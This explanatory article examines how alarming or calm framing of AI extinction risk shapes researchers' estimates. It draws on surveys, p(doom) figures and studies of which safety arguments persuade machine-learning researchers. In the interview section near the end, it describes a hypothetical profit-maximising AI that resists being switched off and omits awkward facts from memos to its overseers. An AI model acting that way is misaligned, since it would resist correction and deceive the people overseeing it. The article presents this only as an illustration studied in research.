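# How pessimistic framing of AI risk affects what researchers believe

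## What is a pessimistic message about AI risk, and how could it change a belief?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Among researchers who build and study AI systems, estimates of this risk range from effectively zero to near certainty. No such catastrophe has happened, so their estimates rest on argument, on the behaviour of present-day systems and partly on what other researchers seem to believe. Since 2023 a number of prominent researchers have warned the public about the risk, some in careful terms and others in very stark ones. A stark warning may well change what other researchers believe, but it is much harder to tell whether they are responding to its starkness or to the facts presented with it.

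### Existential risk, p(doom) and the pessimistic message

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. This definition includes a future in which people survive but never again control their own affairs, but excludes a conventional world war from which humanity could recover. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, recommended sometimes using "extinction risk" instead, because everyone understands the phrase. That term is also narrower, so people who switch between the two can change their claim without noticing. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024, 17 AI safety experts were asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe.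 They most commonly took this to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but some talked about an AI takeover and others about lasting damage to society.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe of this kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists 10–20% for the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also explains that such numbers are hard to compare because many people name no time limit, "doom" may mean extinction or something less, and the figures depend on assumptions about how AI develops and how institutions respond. Christiano's 46%, for example, was for humanity having damaged its future beyond repair within ten years of building powerful AI, while his figure for most humans dying in that period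 was 20%. All these figures are personal judgements about an event without precedent, not measurements, as The Next Web noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

A pessimistic message is a statement that presents AI catastrophe as likely, near or hard to prevent. Real examples vary widely in how much they claim.

- On 30 May 2023 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, signed a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety published with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability and no date, and is only mildly pessimistic.
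- In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade", a post that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, or what will happen before one exists.

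These statements differ in content as well as tone, so a reader who reacts more strongly to the book than to the joint statement may be reacting to the book's bigger claim rather than its tone.

### Who hears the warnings

Three overlapping groups of researchers matter most here. One is academic machine-learning researchers, who publish on AI systems from universities. Much of their work is raising a system's score on a benchmark, a shared test used to compare rival methods. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this habit to a new idea of scientific progress that took hold from the 1980s. Someone with that training will tend to ask what measurement supports a warning. One of the 111 AI experts whom Field (2025) surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* complained of an assigned reading: "There is no evidence, just the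 usual dramatic narrativization of events."

Staff of AI companies often have the same training, but some of them work with models that the public has not seen, so they may have evidence that outsiders lack and cannot easily check. Axios urged readers to take the insiders seriously but called their warnings impossible to validate. Company staff also have a financial interest in how people see their products. Not all of them are alarmed. The few industry respondents in Field's sample were, on average, slightly more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though "industry" in that survey includes many engineers who do not work on the most advanced models.

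The alignment community is made up of researchers and writers who work on keeping advanced AI under human control or in line with human aims. Many of them debate on the web forums LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. They built the field largely outside academia, and Transformer describes the benefits and drawbacks of this in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the community's ideas spread through online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Drawing on that study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes close-knit networks that share jargon and rely heavily on trust and reputation. Members make similar complaints. When asked what mistakes the field had made, the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* commonly mentioned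 relying too much on theoretical argument, being insular, and putting people off with weird or extreme views.

*More Is Different for AI* (2022), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, distinguishes two habits of argument, Engineering and Philosophy. Engineering starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or are small but growing. Philosophy reasons about the limit of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that no current system could act out. Academic researchers lean towards Engineering, while the alignment community has traditionally made more use of Philosophy. So a story about a superintelligent machine may strike one reader as an argument and another as fiction. Readers may also not know the vocabulary. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals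 would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. If a warning relies on that idea without explaining it, a reader who doesn't know it learns little beyond the warning's tone and who wrote it.

### Four routes from a message to a belief

Researchers use "update" to mean a change in how likely someone thinks a claim is after they hear an argument, a fact or another person's opinion. A message can cause an update in at least four ways.

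One way a pessimistic message could change a belief is by giving the reader new facts or arguments, such as how a model behaved in a test or a step of reasoning they had not considered.

Another is framing, a change in wording, emphasis or tone that adds no facts. Pure cases are rarer than they may seem, because rewording often changes the claim. For example, the headline of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the sentence people signed compares priorities and doesn't specify how large the risk is. Context can have an effect similar to framing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while people outside interpret it like a 10% chance that an aircraft fails.

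A third way a message can change a belief is through the speaker's standing, which includes their expertise, position and track record. The 2023 statement comes close to isolating this effect. It is a single sentence that offers no argument. Its preamble, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the signatories hoped to open up discussion. Readers therefore mostly learn who signed it, and those who adopt the signatories' view without checking their reasons are deferring to them.

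The last way a pessimistic message could change a belief is through emotion. Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME* magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), argues that a global shutdown will happen only if policymakers realise that "their own kids are going to die too", and describes the writer and his partner holding each other in the hope that a child called Nina might live. Fear is a state of the reader, while framing is a property of the message. The two are easy to confuse because a change of tone can frighten people, but plain facts stated flatly can frighten them too.

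Real warnings nearly always use several routes at once. Hubinger's post was a reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. Coxon gave inside testimony that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press express fear in private. The accusation that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is frightening framing, and the resignation and inside experience gave Coxon standing. Hubinger's reply added a factual report that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. It also carried the authority of a senior job title and used the blunt words "kill all humans" where a drier phrase was available.

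Suppose a machine-learning researcher read this exchange and moved from 5% to 10%. We couldn't tell the cause from the change alone, because any of the four routes, or some combination, could explain it. The researcher might also have been responding to OpenAI's leaders instead, who had said only days earlier that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase.

### How far a warning should move someone

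Some of this movement is perfectly reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives a way to work out how much. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before new information arrives, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that information if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

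Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The reader then learns that a well-informed colleague is alarmed. If such a colleague would have a 60% chance of being alarmed if the claim were true and a 30% chance if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 2. The posterior odds are 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. The reader is correct to nearly double their estimate, even without hearing an argument.

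The hard part is choosing the ratio. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. If this fully explained the warnings, insiders would be equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, so the ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 5%. A resignation is harder to dismiss this way, because the person gives up a job. But a company with thousands of employees will probably have someone worried enough to quit whether or not the danger is real, so a resignation by some employee is weaker evidence than alarm from the colleague whose judgement the reader trusts most.

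If a second alarmed colleague reached the view independently, again with a ratio of 2, the reader's estimate would rise to about 17%. A colleague who is only repeating the first should not change the estimate, and counting repetition as new evidence is one way that information cascades start. By the same formula, a message confident enough to take a reader from 5% to 95% would have to be backed by evidence 361 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

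"A 5% chance of disaster" and "a 95% chance of no disaster" give the same information. If an experimenter picks between them by coin toss, each wording is equally likely whatever the truth about AI, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the two groups of readers should end up with the same beliefs. Any difference between the groups is an effect of wording. The coin toss matters because a colleague who *chooses* to say "5% chance of disaster" may be revealing that they are worried, which is a small amount of real information.

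### What evidence could separate the routes

A convincing test therefore needs to assign people at random to read the alarming or the calm version, so that the two groups do not differ systematically. It needs to measure belief before and after the message to show how far each person moved. It also needs a control group that reads something harmless, since people may shift a little just from thinking about the question twice. Finally, it needs a follow-up some weeks later, because a fright can raise someone's estimate for an afternoon without changing their settled view.

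Comparing versions of a pessimistic message can show which route changed a belief only if the versions differ in a single respect. To test the effect of the author's standing, the experimenter changes the named author and keeps the text the same. To test emotion, the experimenter keeps the author and the facts the same but adds or removes emotional passages, such as those about children. To test an argument, the experimenter adds or removes only that argument.

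Field's survey partly followed this design. Participants rated nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, then read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control was a *WIRED* article that avoids the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough for Field to establish an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they split evenly, so the survey could easily have missed a modest shift. Field did not contact them again later. The passages also differed in author, argument and tone, so even if Russell's readers had moved clearly further than Aschenbrenner's, Field could not have told whether Russell's reasoning,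 calmer manner or reputation was responsible.

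## How worried are AI researchers, and how much depends on the wording of the question?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and questioned far more of them than Field did. In October 2023, its typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. The group also randomly assigns people different versions of a question, so its surveys can measure how wording affects the answers. Some changes in wording barely affected the answers, while others shifted predicted dates by decades.

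### The 5% figure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, reports the 2023 survey results. The team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. Researchers in industry and those with many citations were noticeably less likely to reply.

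Nearly every respondent estimated the chance of an extinction-like outcome twice. Early in the survey, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist one day, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. At the end, the software gave them one of three more direct questions at random. All three concerned the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) gives the exact wordings and the results.

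| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct: "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Direct: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
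| Direct: "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Even on the general question, one respondent in ten gave at least 25%.

The medians hardly differ, but people asked about loss of control gave higher figures on average than people asked the broader question. These averages are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, and the smaller 2022 survey had the same reversal, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the broader question. One likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine and so easier to believe.

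The general question, by contrast, produced a surprisingly low mean of 9%. "Extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were assuming that the machines would exist, so the estimates should have been higher. But respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, including one whose example was rapid growth in human flourishing, and this probably lowered the share they gave to disaster. The same group of people, asked about much the same thing, can therefore give an average nearly twice as high at the end of a survey as at the beginning.

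Researchers who give a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome can still be optimistic overall. Among respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mixture in a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues. In that survey, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

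Some researchers evidently take the danger of AI seriously but think that much of the alarm about it is ill-informed. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, these two groups must overlap.

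### What changed after the first big warnings

AI Impacts had run a nearly identical survey in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT, an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 all appeared between the two surveys. If public warnings strongly raise researchers' estimates, the 2023 figures should be higher than the 2022 ones.

Researchers were not more worried in the later survey. On the general question, the median stayed at 5%, as in 2016, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On the two direct questions that appeared in both years, the means barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on one and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the other. Respondents had clearly noticed that AI was advancing, because the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060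 to 2047.

This is weak evidence about framing, because nobody assigned the warnings at random and the two surveys did not follow the same individuals. AI Impacts also added four venues in 2023, although respondents from the original two answered similarly to those from the new ones. The warnings could have raised estimates while something else, such as familiarity with chatbots, lowered them. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a large effect on the typical researcher.

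The best-known numbers on researchers' fears all describe opinion in October 2023, so they predate the most capable AI systems and most of the starkest warnings. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but Grace's methodology *FAQ* (2025) still described the results as "coming soon" that October, and AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026.

Earlier surveys by other teams gave lower or less definite results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That statement did not specify how likely something must be to count as plausible, so a researcher who put the chance at 5% could honestly have agreed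 or disagreed.

### The same survey gives 2040, 2047 and 2116

The largest wording effect in the 2023 survey concerned timelines. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. It asked others the same question about every *occupation*, which it called full automation of labour. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

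Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are 69 years apart. There was a similar gap in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one sample. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the one about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring practical obstacles to mind. Some people may also have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, although they were asked to consider only whether this would be feasible.

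A second experiment kept the event the same and changed only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years (*fixed years*). The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90% (*fixed probabilities*). Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years should answer "50%" for 20 years in the first format and "20 years" for 50% in the second. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

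Researchers who were asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain fixed years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057. Those who were asked when it would reach certain fixed probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. The question format therefore shifted the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13 years the combined forecast had moved since 2022. Fixed years gave later dates in the earlier surveys too, and Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate.

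An advocate could accurately cite the survey's 2040 date to alarm readers or its 2116 date to reassure them. In a study of persuasion, if an experimenter asks for a probability before a warning and a date after it, the change of format could easily hide the warning's effect.

The way a question is asked can change estimates of the probability of extinction even more than estimates of dates. Grace and colleagues describe a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their own answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other participants' by a factor of almost a million. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, a 5% median would be very weak evidence of what they believe.

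Grace doubts that they would. A person whose real estimate is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the topic, and so have probably met other examples of small probabilities, also give somewhat higher figures than the rest. Both arguments are reasonable but indirect. Giving the lightning example to a random half of the next survey's respondents would test the question directly.

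People can also misread a survey's results. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute post about its panel of AI experts, appeared to say that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. A panellist could be sure that rapid progress would not happen and still expect 23% of the panel to think it had. The institute then changed the wording of its report.

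### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which appeared after the preprint made headlines in January 2024, he complained that "many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and noted that nobody had asked them to justify their estimates.

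Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Some researchers distrusted the survey because AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

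Grace's FAQ does not mention Dietterich by name, but it answers most of these complaints. Much of it is about who took part:

- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if every one of the missing people had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.
- Only about 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have been a large share of the sample.
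- Respondents who had thought about those impacts only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.
- Funding for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so AI Impacts had little reason to please any particular funder.

These replies make it unlikely that a crowd of activists produced the 5% median. They cannot rule out a difference between the people who replied and the 85% who did not, which Grace lists among the survey's limitations. But Grace says the aim was to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and a far from perfect sample is enough for that. About 1,560 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, which disproves the claim whatever the others think.

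Dietterich objects mainly to how a question affects the person answering it, and the evidence for this is mixed. His complaint about the built-in assumption applies to the general question. The three direct questions did not ask anyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and their mean estimates were higher, so there is no sign that the assumption inflated the estimates. Van Erven objects to the missing mechanism, but leaving it out may even have lowered the estimates. The one direct question that named a cause, loss of control, received the highest estimates.

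A broader worry is that asking for a probability of extinction makes extinction seem like a realistic possibility. Grace points out that four differently worded questions produced medians of 5% or 10%, but all four mentioned extinction and asked for a number. If these features raise people's estimates, they would do so on every version, and the medians would still be similar. The responses from people who had barely thought about the subject show that enthusiasts did not create the 5% figure, but they also suggest that many respondents made up a number on the spot, and such a number is probably easier to influence.

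Grace also concedes that because the direct questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. Yet headlines in January 2024 announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which is a more frightening claim than the one most respondents were asked about.

### Why only 3% name extinction as their greatest worry

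O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) instead avoided suggesting any danger. In June and July 2024 they asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They wrote to 99,516 people with recent AI papers in an online repository, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, while Grace's FAQ gives 4%, a figure that fits the number of surveys analysed.

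Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and excluding other ways of thinking about risk.

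The 3% also depends on how Karanam labeled the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she explains that she sorted them by hand after an automated method failed to help. Existential risk was one of about fifty labels. "Alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate labels, whereas the AI Impacts questions combine permanent disempowerment with extinction. Together, the three labels cover at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could carry up to three labels. That is still a small minority, but more than double the headline figure.

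Karanam answers her own title with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow. A person's greatest worry is different from the probability they give to a disaster. A researcher who believes there is a 5% chance that AI will one day cause extinction, and who sees AI-generated misinformation spreading every week, may well name misinformation as their single greatest worry. If every researcher answered this way, the median probability of extinction would be 5%, but none would name extinction as their top worry.

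The AI Impacts survey supports this reading, and its results differ from UCL's far less than the two surveys' headlines do. AI Impacts gave 1,345 respondents a list of eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were set wrongly ranked seventh. When asked about concern instead of probability, a sample with a median extinction estimate of 5% therefore produced an ordering much like UCL's.

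Whether a researcher expects very capable AI at all seems to matter more. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This gives some support to Dietterich's point about assumptions. A question that begins "assume that such machines will exist" skips over whether they will, and researchers' views on that are correlated with what they fear.

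Someone who doubts that such machines are coming may see a vivid warning about them as more of the hype they already dislike.

### Why safety leaders give higher numbers

People who work on existential risk for a living give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in that field and in AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody gave less than 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

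The closest comparison is the AI Impacts question with the 100-year limit, where the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%. The surveys are more than two years apart, and the summit's respondents were selected in several ways, so the difference can't simply be attributed to what safety leaders have read or heard. People who think the risk is small seldom make a career of reducing it, and those who change their minds may leave. The organisers then chose whom to invite, and some attendees did not answer or did not agree to publication. In an online discussion of the results, one critic argued that the guest list favoured a particular circle within AI safety.

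Selection alone can produce a gap of this size, without anyone changing their mind. On the AI Impacts question with the 100-year limit, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and a quarter gave about 20% or more. If a conference had invited only the 41%, around three in five of its guests would have given about 20% or more, so the median there would have been at least about 20%.

The safety leaders' high estimates may still be accurate. They may have found better evidence or spent more time on the arguments. Alarming messages may also have influenced their views. A survey taken once cannot show whether people became worried because they joined the field or joined because they were worried. The same uncertainty applies to the AI Impacts finding that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates.

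Even in this group, thinking a catastrophe quite likely did not necessarily mean wanting more effort to go into preventing it. The organisers also asked where the field should put more or less effort. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards less effort on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over, and strongly towards more on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The lean away from misaligned AI came almost entirely from those who expected human-level AI after 2032. Some may have thought that misaligned AI already gets a large share of the field's effort. A warning that raises someone's p(doom) therefore need not change what they think is worth working on.

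## Which arguments about AI risk do machine-learning researchers find convincing?

It is hard to infer researchers' reasons from the probability they assign to AI risk. One researcher might put the risk at 5% because they doubt that very capable AI will ever exist, and another because they expect it soon but trust engineers to control it. An argument that persuades the first may not persuade the second, so between 2022 and 2025 several people asked machine-learning researchers about the arguments. Many of those researchers disliked alarm and speculation, but a good share accepted the central arguments when somebody explained them.

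### Eight introductions to AI safety

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (December 2022) reports a small pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns. They chose authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it (from "I hated it" to "I loved it"), how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

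Four of the introductions came from established machine-learning researchers: Steinhardt, Russell, Sam Bowman of New York University and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Christiano gave a talk on current alignment research, and Gates gave one on the interviews. The other two argued most directly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why a deep-learning system might come to pursue the wrong goals. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued that power-seeking AI systems are an existential risk.

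| Introduction | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, first posts of *More Is Different for AI* | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Gates, talk on what AI researchers think | 2nd | joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Bowman, why language researchers should engage with safety | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | 3rd |
| Schulman, frequent arguments about alignment | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
| Russell, myths about AI risk | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
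| Christiano, talk on alignment research | joint 6th | not placed | joint 4th |
| Cotra, why alignment could be hard | joint 6th | joint last | joint 4th |
| Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 8th | joint last | 8th |

The ranks are approximate. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and a reader of the post calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time. That isn't quite the right test, because it treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, but the difference between first and second place still deserves little weight. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more informative.

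In written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fears. Gates and Burns noted that the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces were popular among effective altruists, and concluded that material that appeals to that audience may not work for machine-learning researchers.

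### Tone, author or subject?

The study can't establish that calm, technical texts persuade researchers and alarming ones do not, because the introductions differed in almost every respect. Steinhardt's posts mostly argue that AI systems develop surprising new behaviour as they grow, and a commenter pointed out that they barely discuss risk until the last of the four. A reader could agree with nearly everything in them and still think extinction absurd. Carlsmith argues for a far larger claim, so his lower agreement score may have had nothing to do with his tone.

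Gates's talk came second for liking even though it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, so the subject alone did not make researchers dislike a text. They possibly liked the talk because it reported the views of other machine-learning researchers, including objections, so the audience heard its own doubts discussed. The author's standing doesn't fully explain the ranking. Christiano had helped to develop the training of language models on human feedback, yet his talk ranked well below that of Gates, who was not an AI researcher. But participants could see every author's name, and they probably knew that Gates was running the study and would be paying them.

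The order of reading may also have mattered. Everyone read Russell and Bowman first, then Steinhardt, then Carlsmith and Cotra. Carlsmith's argument might have seemed less strange if readers had already heard Gates describe how colleagues reacted to similar claims, but that talk came near the end.

Gates and Burns measured how much people liked and agreed with a text, not how far it changed their minds. Someone can love an essay that confirms what they already think or dislike one that leaves them worried. Commenters suggested asking participants how much each piece had shifted their views on existential risk, and swapping the authors' names to measure the effect of status. Gates thought status clearly mattered but didn't expect to have the time or money to test it.

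### What researchers object to in conversation

Gates interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 were chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates asked nearly all 97 about two claims. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

The second claim was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates illustrated it with an AI that runs a company and has been told to maximise profit. The AI notices that its plans fail whenever someone shuts it down. Nobody gave it a wish to survive, but staying switched on helps it make a profit. If it needs human approval for its plans, it also has a reason to leave awkward facts out of the memo it gives the people in charge. Instrumental convergence is the idea that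 the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, such as curing a disease or winning at chess.

The researchers split on both claims. Fifty-five of the 97 called the first one valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 said so of the second. Plenty of them wavered. Of the 95 who responded to the first claim, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 people gave both verdicts within a single interview. The same objections kept coming up:

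- Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI.
- They will test a system before releasing it, and will catch dangerous behaviour then.
- Nobody will give an AI an objective that creates the danger, and humans or other AIs will supervise it.
- Humans have alignment problems with one another too, which puts some limit on how bad the problem can be.
- An AI doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to be safe.

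Seventeen people also thought that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 considered AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

A gentler tone would not answer these objections. Someone who expects testing to catch dangerous behaviour needs evidence that a system could behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Researchers who doubted that very general AI will ever exist were less likely to accept either claim, and softening the description of what such a machine might do would not have addressed that doubt.

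Five or six months later, Gates asked 86 of the interviewees whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who answered, 42 said yes, though a yes could mean a change in either direction, and 12 said that it had led them to do something new in their work. People who had accepted the first claim were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest were (about 60%). None of the 13 people who had said they were interested in working on alignment reported doing anything new.

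The interviews were also loosely controlled. Gates skipped some questions when a participant seemed uninterested or frustrated. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked the results. The study had no comparison group of people who had talked to Gates about something else.

### Which explanations worked for Hobbhahn

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) reports on between 100 and 200 informal conversations that Hobbhahn had as a master's and then doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany. He spoke mostly with other doctoral students, at talks, poster sessions and group meetings. Most people were more open than he had expected, but many thought he meant fairness or self-driving cars, and they found deliberate harm, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much more plausible than an accident.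 The intuition that AI is a tool that will do what people want seemed very strong to him.

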